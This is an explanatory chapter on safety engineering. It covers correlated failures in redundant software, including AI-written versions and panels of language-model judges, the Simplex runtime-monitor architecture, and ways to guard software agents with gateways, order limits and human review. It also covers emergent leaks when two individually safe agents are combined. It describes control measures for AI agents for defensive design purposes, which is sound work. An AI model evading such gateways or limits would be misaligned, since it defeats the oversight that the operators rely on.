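A backup is useless against a fault it shares completely with the primary. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and motion. One was active, and the other was a backup running in parallel with identical hardware and software.

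The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had written it for Ariane 4, where the number always fit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster and the number became too large. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, because its writers were planning for random hardware faults and expected the backup to take over. But the backup had already shut down for the same reason, up to 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

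The calculation that caused the error served no purpose after lift-off. The second unit would have protected the rocket against a broken circuit, but it ran the same program and so had the same bugs. Similarly, running three copies of robot B's detector on separate computers would protect against the failure of one computer, but all three copies would miss the same pane of glass if they were given the same picture.

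### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, engineers try to avoid shared bugs by having several people or teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a vote. Early analyses of the method assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

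Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to evaluate 15 geometric conditions on simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Before being accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

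Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to check for 180. The students had not copied from their neighbours, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

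The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs for Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually, tested too little and solved too small a problem. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments with available failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and the critics had published no test of independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also found that failures weren't independent.

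The reply is convincing on independence, but it can't show how large the effect would be for professional teams. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training and a stable specification drastically reduced joint failures.

Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 18 times less often than single programs. The programs' individual failure rates imply that, if failures had been independent, the groups would have failed over 600 times less often than single programs.

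### Inputs that are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, describe this with a function θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a randomly chosen program. Two programs chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ²:

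average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will normally fail together more often than independence predicts.

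Suppose that one picture in 100 shows glass, and that each detector misses 10% of the glass and nothing else. Each detector's overall miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. But two detectors now miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent. Two-out-of-three voting has a miss rate of 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028, more than a quarter of one detector's rate.

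If each detector missed 60% of the glass, a majority vote would do worse, missing 64.8%. Each additional pair of detectors would raise that figure. Eckhardt and Lee also give a less extreme example, where they assume that a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty they assume, it takes seventeen.

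In Littlewood and Miller's extension of this theory, if two groups of programmers find different inputs hard, two programs, one from each group, may fail together less often than two from the same group. If one group's hard inputs were the other's easy ones, the programs could even fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

### AI-written versions

The work of writing a program several times used to limit N-version programming, but AI has made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million further tests, at least two of those 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

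Ron and colleagues then had all 17,296 possible groups of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting was very good at removing errors that only one program made. It did little to reduce shared errors, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. The published totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so any group with two of these programs also failed on those inputs.

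Most of these failures came from a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would enclose them. Correcting this mistake would have removed nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Using only programs from OpenAI's Codex agent would also have worked, because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

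In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts each, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, and on edge cases 72% did.

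They counted a program or group as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts, by which about 68% of the retained programs were fully correct.) They also calculated what share of the gain expected under independence the groups of three achieved:

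| What the versions had in common | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore matters most, and rewording the prompt makes little difference. Even so, the best pair of models was slightly less reliable (0.97) than the best single model (0.98). Most of the twelve models were small or already dated. The stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models may do better together, but repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

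Almeida and colleagues tested whether people and AI find different inputs hard. They used three contest problems, thousands of human programs written before language models were common, and programs from 14 models. Their pairs failed only if both programs failed, which is a more lenient rule than majority voting. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program:

| Problem and failure rate of single programs | Two human | Two AI | One of each | If independent |
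|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, though their failures on Factovisors were still far from independent. For 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time on three-quarters of the test inputs, while programs from commercial models failed on only about 2.5% of those inputs. Littlewood and Miller's theory requires this kind of difference.

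The largest improvement ratios are misleading. Pairing human programs with weaker, locally run models gave a ratio of more than 2.9 million on 3n+1, but Almeida and colleagues note that nearly all of this reliability came from the human program. Their evidence on mixing programming languages is more favourable than that of the other two studies, since pairing C++ with Java sometimes did better than independent failures would predict. Three small problems are too few to settle that disagreement.

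### Language models that vote or check one another

Builders of AI systems often have several language models answer the same question, or have a panel of models judge another model's work. If the panel has n members and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, it is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, made from several models and prompts, to check product labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.36 = 2.8 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found little benefit from more than five judges.

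Correlations between models' errors can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a November study of three models that predicted share prices, the correlation was 0.96. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

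Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared wrong answers about twice as often as expected by chance.

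Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a misconception. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Multiple-choice tests of shared errors should therefore rotate the order of the options.

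Panels can still be worthwhile, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. A panel is more likely to help if its members are about equally good, because a vote can otherwise drown out the best one. In the warehouse, a second model might catch an agent's random slip in a parts order, but its approval is weak evidence that the order is right if both models misread the supplier's catalogue in the same way. (Models that read one another's messages can also spread errors, which is a matter for testing the assembled system.)

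### Deciding whether to add a backup

Engineers should first decide which failure worries them, since each kind of backup helps with some failures and shares others:

| Failure | Backup that may help | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| A computer breaks | An identical computer | Software, specification, perhaps the power supply |
| A program has a bug | A program by a different model or person | Specification, hard inputs |
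| Cameras miss glass | An ultrasonic rangefinder | Brakes, panes at awkward angles |
| The specification is wrong | None built to the same specification | The error itself |

The engineers should then run all the versions on the same inputs and count both individual and joint failures. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 obstacles in 100,000 test pictures. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 100 × 100/100,000 = 0.1, so finding ten would show that the failures are strongly correlated. If either detector can stop the robot, the pair would miss one obstacle in 10,000, ten times fewer than one detector alone but a hundred times more than if the failures were independent. Measuring much lower failure rates would take far more tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that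 experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems need.

The gain from redundancy has to outweigh the drawbacks of the mechanism that combines the outputs. If stopping is always safe, two versions and a rule that either can stop the robot may be enough, although false alarms can nearly double. A system that must keep going needs at least three versions and a voter, and a bug in the voter can defeat all of them. Correct versions can also disagree near the stopping threshold, where one may measure 1.49 metres and send Stop while another measures 1.51 and sends Go. Taking the median of three distances is better than voting on the commands, because a single wild reading can't push the result outside the range of the other two.

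Voting also takes time, because the voter has to wait for at least two answers. In the earlier timing calculation, an extra delay of more than about 17 milliseconds would mean robot B needed more than 1.5 metres to stop.

The extra versions also make verification harder. They multiply the number of states to check, and Bassan and colleagues showed that voting can make even simple models hard to analyse. Engineers can avoid some of this work by proving only that the voter returns the middle value, whatever the versions do. But that proof establishes the robot's safety only when at least two distances are accurate, and for learned detectors the evidence of that accuracy is still a measured rate of joint failures.

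Before paying for redundancy, the engineers should compare the group of detectors with its best single member and with other uses of the same money. They should also examine each joint failure. If seven of the ten joint misses show untaped glass, taping the glass could prevent those seven and reduce the pair's miss rate from ten to three in 100,000, without a third detector or a voter.

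## Limiting a complex controller with a simple verified one

A backup can be simpler than the part it protects. Robot B's planner finds good paths through a busy warehouse, but robot A's one-line rule can keep the robot safe by stopping it in time. Engineers could let the planner drive, verify only the rule, and have the rule take over whenever the planner brings the robot too close to an obstacle. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 paper. The architecture offers a way to avoid the trade-off between robustness and verifiability, because engineers can make the planner more complex without lengthening the safety proof.

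### A simple program that guards a complex one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and they set a timer. If it finishes in time, a short program checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of the fast program.

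A robot's commands are harder to check, because nobody can define the one correct path around a pallet. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after a command is carried out. If it could, the complex controller stays in charge, and otherwise the simple one takes over. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the system as it runs, makes this decision many times a second. The Boeing 777 was designed in a similar way, with new, elaborate software for normal flight control and a secondary controller based on the much simpler control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

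Unlike three detectors that vote, these two controllers are deliberately unequal. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, gives the reasoning. In Sha's model, a program of complexity C on which engineers spend effort E runs for a fixed period without failing with probability e^(−C/E). Suppose the program has a complexity of 1 and the engineers have 10 units of effort to spend:

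| How they spend it | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| One program | 0.905 |
| Three versions that vote | 0.833 |
| Three versions and a perfect check on their answers | 0.983 |
| One program, a backup of complexity 0.1 and a perfect check | 0.996 |

Voting does worse than a single program here because each version gets only a third of the effort, but it would do better if the total effort were above about 22 units. The model assumes that the versions fail independently and that the check takes no effort. Foo notes that Sha thought independence and a perfect check were hard to achieve. The model explains why a simple backup is worth the effort, but it can't predict how reliable a real one will be.

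### The safe region

The safe region is the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover without breaking the specification on the way. For robot B, a state consists of its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead. The region must end before the obstacle. Foo compares ending it at the obstacle to braking just before hitting a wall.

Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second squared, and its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the monitor finds an obstacle too close (the 200-millisecond bound proved for its modules). It travels 0.4 metres before braking and 1.0 metre while braking, a total of 1.4 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act at 1.6 metres. With a threshold of 1.4 metres, a robot measured at 1.41 metres could be at 1.21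 metres by the next check, too close to stop in time.

This conflicts with the robot's card, which includes obstacles that first come into view at 1.5 metres. The engineers could raise that figure to 1.6 metres, or lower the limit to exactly 1.5 by checking every 0.05 seconds.

A slower robot can go closer, but only if the limit allows for the worst command the planner might give. At a steady 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop, or 0.55 with the allowance for the monitor. If the planner has just commanded an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot may speed up for 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, travelling 0.39 metres and reaching 1.6 metres per second. It then needs another 0.64 metres to stop, so the limit must be 1.03 metres, nearly twice the 0.55 metres needed at a steady speed.

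On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres to stop from top speed, before any allowance for the monitor. The guarantee depends on a dry floor, so it no longer holds. A monitor set to 1.6 metres would work as designed, but the robot would still hit the obstacle at about 1.3 to 1.4 metres per second.

Stopping does not work as a safe fallback for a system that has to keep balancing, such as a rod held upright by a motor. For these systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity calculated from the state that always falls while the simple controller is running. It is similar to the height of a ball rolling in a bowl, where friction keeps the ball from rising above its starting height. If every state where the function is below a certain value is acceptable, the simple controller can recover from any of them.

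### What engineers must prove about the switch

The conditions that Foo and Sha list amount to four claims:

| Claim | What it means for robot B |
|---|---|
| The monitor switches in time, whatever the planner commands | At top speed, it sends Stop by 1.6 m |
| The simple controller succeeds from every state in the safe region | The robot then stops within 1.4 m |
| Faults in the complex part can't damage the simple part | The planner can't overwrite the monitor's memory or block its signal to the brakes |
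| The simple part always runs on time | A check starts every 0.1 s, however busy the planner is |

Nothing in the table concerns the quality of the planner, so its supplier can replace it without invalidating the proof.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, show how to separate a complex controller from a simple one on a single chip. They balanced a pendulum with a small neural network running under Linux, and ran the monitor and a simple controller under a separate real-time operating system. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, gave each side its own processors and memory. In less than half a microsecond, the monitor combined two angles and two speeds into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the safe region. When a strong push led the network towards instability,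 the monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance.

Sending measurements to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.976 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor also checked for late commands, so a delay in Linux would trigger the simple controller instead of toppling the pendulum.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't establish all four claims. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. They left the prediction out because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests.

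### What caution costs

A monitor that intervenes too early wastes the abilities of the complex controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured this loss on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The complex controller was a neural network trained on recorded drives. The simple one steered towards a point 1 metre ahead at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Each controller drove a square track 30 times:

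| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| The same network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Network, training cut short | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| The same network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Simple controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Standard controller that slows for bends | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

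Simplex kept the robot within the limit with both networks, but the robot was hardly faster than with the simple controller alone and strayed further from the path. The standard controller, which uses no network, was almost twice as fast and also stayed within 1 metre. On a gently curved track, Simplex with the fully trained network was 9% faster than the simple controller, but the standard controller was again much faster than either.

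Part of the loss came from the rule for handing control back. If the monitor hands it back as soon as the robot re-enters the safe region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, and the combination can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Jäger and colleagues therefore kept the simple controller in charge for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, which is most of one side of the square. Nesti and colleagues used two thresholds instead of a fixed wait. Their monitor took control from the network when the number reached 1 and returned it only when the number fell below 0.1.

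Another remedy is to calculate the safe region for the robot's current conditions instead of the worst conditions it might meet. For robot B, the limit is 1.6 metres on a dry floor and 2.6 metres on a wet one. It can use 1.6 if the floor ahead is known to be dry; otherwise it has to use 2.6.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, calculated in advance the positions and headings from which a simple controller could recover, for each range of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While the vehicle was driving, the monitor combined the results for the curvatures just ahead, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

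They also gave the monitor two simple controllers, both versions of the standard controller in the table. One could recover from further away and the other drove faster. In simulation, the complex controller could stray 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres when the monitor had only one of the simple controllers. This gain is modest, given that the second controller also has to be safe.

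### When the robot differs from the model

A safe region is only as good as the equations behind it. Jäger and colleagues first simulated a robot that obeyed their equations exactly, and reversed the complex controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Predicting one control cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. They then injected faults into a real robot as it drove in circles. Adding up their results for three curvatures and three choices of simple controller gives:

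| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Greatest distance from the path | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensated for these omissions, but the 0.75 seconds came from trial and error, so the safety claim for the real robot depends on tests. If the interventions were independent, 70 interventions without a violation would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. The monitor later guarded a neural network on three runs of an urban track, predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres.

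The 2025 experiment by Jäger and colleagues had a similar gap. They had estimated the safe region from 1.2 million simulations, which implied a maximum deviation of 0.681 metres. The robot deviated by 0.936 metres on the square track because the simulated paths had not included such sharp turns.

### Correcting a command instead of switching

A safety filter lets the complex controller run the system and changes its risky commands as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. These filters allow only commands under which h falls no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value.

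For robot B, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus a margin of 0.5 metres, and the multiple could be 1 per second. As the robot approaches, h falls at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ h. The robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres, and 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres. It slows down gradually, which gives the planner time to steer around the obstacle.

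If reaction time is ignored, a robot driving as fast as this rule allows has to brake at a rate numerically equal to its speed. At 2 metres per second, that is 2 metres per second squared, which is the most the brakes can deliver on a dry floor. On a wet floor they can deliver only half of that, so no available command satisfies the rule. Jäger and colleagues list such cases among the weaknesses of these filters. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is also an open problem. The calculation may not finish in time, and the correction can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the region.

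A shield limits a complex controller by removing unsafe actions from its choices. For example, if a robot at a junction might collide with something by going straight on, the shield lets it turn only left or right. Engineers can also blend the complex controller's commands with those of the simple one, giving the simple one more weight as the robot gets closer to danger. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers equally far right, averaging their commands would send the robot straight into it.

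Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for robots with little computing power, but they base this on earlier papers and didn't test Simplex against a filter. For robot B, the rule v ≤ h is about as easy to check as a switch and should cause fewer abrupt stops. The engineers could use the rule for everyday driving and keep the emergency stop in case the rule fails.

### A monitor that has to see

All these calculations use the distance to the obstacle. If the monitor gets that distance from robot B's detector and the detector misses a pane of glass, the monitor's calculation will leave out the glass too.

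*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory in which model cars collided because a camera system estimated their positions badly. Crenshaw's revised system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence, so that other components could stop any car whose position was uncertain. This helps only if the system can detect its own uncertainty, which robot A's rangefinder could not do when it faced the glass.

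A better solution is to give the monitor a simple detector of its own. An earlier design called Perception Simplex used lidar and a conventional program that groups nearby points. It provably detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k is 0.1 and b is 0.1 metres, the guarantee at 1.6 metres covers only obstacles at least 26 centimetres high. It covers a 20-centimetre box only within 1 metre, so a warehouse with such boxes would have to limit the robot to just under 1.5 metres per second. The guarantee also assumes that the lidar works properly, so clear glass would still have to be marked with tape or detected with an ultrasonic sensor.

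A detector this simple can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so the car brakes too often. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the monitor use lane boundaries from the learned system. They tested the design in a driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, as if the learned system had missed a parked obstacle. There were ten runs of each kind:

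| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can rely on the system it checks without harm if the lane detector is working and exchanges no information with the learned obstacle detector. But their definition of independence covers only information flow, and two detectors that never communicate can still fail together when low sun blinds them. In the experiment, a single network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs.

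Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. If wrong lanes alone would cause an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle would cause one 50% of the time, and wrong lanes mislead the monitor 40% of the time, then the formulas from Bansal and colleagues give an accident risk of 10% with Perception Simplex and 28% with Synergistic Simplex. The risk is higher with Synergistic Simplex because wrong lanes can also stop the car from braking for an obstacle straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues correctly point out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and that neither design claims to cover this case. Even so, engineers should measure how often lane and obstacle detection fail together before adopting Synergistic Simplex.

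### When stopping isn't safe

Simplex is easiest to apply when the system can stop safely. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the 777's secondary controller has to be able to fly it. A robot that stops on a forklift crossing creates a new hazard. (The section on running a system after release covers whole fleets that have done harm by stopping.) The more the fallback has to do, the more complex it becomes and the harder it is to verify, so the original trade-off between capability and verifiability returns.

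It sometimes helps to warn the complex controller before taking over. When Bansal and colleagues tested a car with an obstacle in its lane, the monitor prevented every collision, but the car always ended up stopped behind the obstacle. In a separate simulator, they passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could use it. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the monitor had to brake. Emergency braking remained available for the other runs, so this improvement didn't require trusting the planner.

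### Software agents

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use language models and similar systems. The models may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but they don't control the machine directly, and a component that is uncertain has to report "unknown". The paper is a research agenda for physical systems, where engineers can still calculate a safe region. A software agent that orders parts for a warehouse has no stopping distance, so engineers have to check its permissions and outputs instead.

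A useful model is Sha's example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. The painkillers are lethal in large amounts, and nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely, so the pump has to be safe however often they press it. Such pumps typically limit the size of each dose and enforce a minimum time between doses, without checking whether the patient is in pain. Similarly, the agent's orders reach the suppliers only through a program that rejects any order for more than 100 items. The program also needs a daily limit, because sixty orders of 100 items would still buy 6,000.

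The nearest equivalent of a stopping distance is the time available to undo an action. Suppose a supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, a person reviews the orders every 8 hours, and cancelling one takes up to 2 hours. Any bad order the reviewer recognises is then cancelled at least 14 hours before the deadline. Nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it, so someone has to approve each email before the agent sends it.

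The requirement to protect the simple part carries over almost unchanged. The agent must have no way to reach a supplier except through the gateway, and no permission to edit the limits. Engineers can prove both properties for ordinary software. But they have no formula for determining whether an email will mislead a customer, and if they use a second language model to check it, that model may make the same mistake as the agent.

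Blocking an agent can also leave a job half done. If the agent has cancelled an old order and the gateway then rejects the replacement, the warehouse gets no parts. The gateway should check both steps before it carries out either, and place the new order before cancelling the old one.

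## Testing the assembled system for emergent behaviour

A gateway can limit what one agent orders, and a monitor can stop one robot before it hits an obstacle. But a warehouse runs many agents and robots at once, and some failures occur only when they interact. Emergent behaviour is system behaviour that arises from interactions between the parts and that no part shows alone. It can be useful or harmful, and engineers often have to run the whole system to find it.

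### A jam that no single robot causes

Suppose robots drive round a 90-metre loop at 2 metres per second. When one stops, the robots behind it form a queue, with 2.5 metres from the front of one to the front of the next. Each robot sets off one second after the robot ahead, which has moved 2 metres by then, so robots leave the queue 4.5 metres apart. (This ignores the time they take to brake and speed up.)

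The loop has room for 20 robots at that spacing. With 19, every queue eventually clears, and about 25 robots pass any given point each minute. With 25 on the loop, they can all drive 3.6 metres apart as long as none of them stops. If one stops, a queue forms and never clears. If k robots are standing 2.5 metres apart and the rest are 4.5 metres apart, then 2.5k + 4.5(25 − k) = 90, so k is about 11. About 18 robots then pass any given point each minute, so adding six robots has cut the traffic by more than a quarter.

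A test of one robot can't reveal the jam, because each robot drives and stops as its engineers specified. A test with 19 robots would miss it too. But anyone who knows the rules can predict the jam on paper. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) calls such behaviour weakly emergent, meaning that it may surprise people at first but they can easily explain it afterwards from the parts and their interactions. Behaviour is strongly emergent if no model of the parts is enough to explain it. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* reserves "strong emergence" for rarer events, such as the appearance of the genetic code or of human language, which created systems with rules of their own.

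Engineers can treat emergence in software as weak, since the programs and their inputs (including any random numbers) determine what happens. This helps them explain a failure afterwards but may not help them predict one. As with the Game of Life, running a system may be the quickest way to find out what it will do.

According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), work on language models most commonly defines an "emergent" ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. That definition concerns the size of a single model, whereas this section is about interaction between several parts.

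### Two safe agents that leak together

A system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Suppose one warehouse agent can read staff records but can't contact anyone outside, and another can email suppliers but can't open any records. Neither can leak private data on its own. Engineers then let the mail agent query the records agent. When a supplier asks who can open the gate on Sunday night, the records agent finds the name and home telephone number of the person on duty, and the mail agent sends both to the supplier. Private data has leaked even though each agent did its job correctly.

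*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, a system has a list of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together give it another one. Applying the rules to the list until nothing new appears gives everything the system can do, and the system is safe if the result includes nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two safe systems can form an unsafe one when combined. The proof needs only one rule, such as "reading records and sending mail together make a leak possible". An ordinary diagram, with arrows from one capability to another, can't express that rule without an extra point that stands for "both", so Spera uses a hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points at once.

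Spera acknowledges that the underlying fact is old. Security specialists have studied for decades how people can combine permissions to do something that no single permission allows, and logicians knew of equivalent results. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. Spera holds a provisional patent on the method and so has a commercial interest in its use.

The theorem shows that checking each agent separately isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out proofs about the whole system. Contracts between modules can still work if one contract covers the path between the agents, for example by guaranteeing that nothing from the staff records reaches an outgoing email.

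If engineers know all the rules, a computer can check a new combination of agents almost instantly. Finding the rules is much harder, because forty capabilities form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and somebody has to notice which are dangerous. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents, and 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but this figure doesn't show how many are harmful.

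### What changes when engineers add agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, and gave each combination the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The five architectures were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The table shows how the success rate changed, relative to a single agent's, under the worst and best team architecture for each task:

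| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

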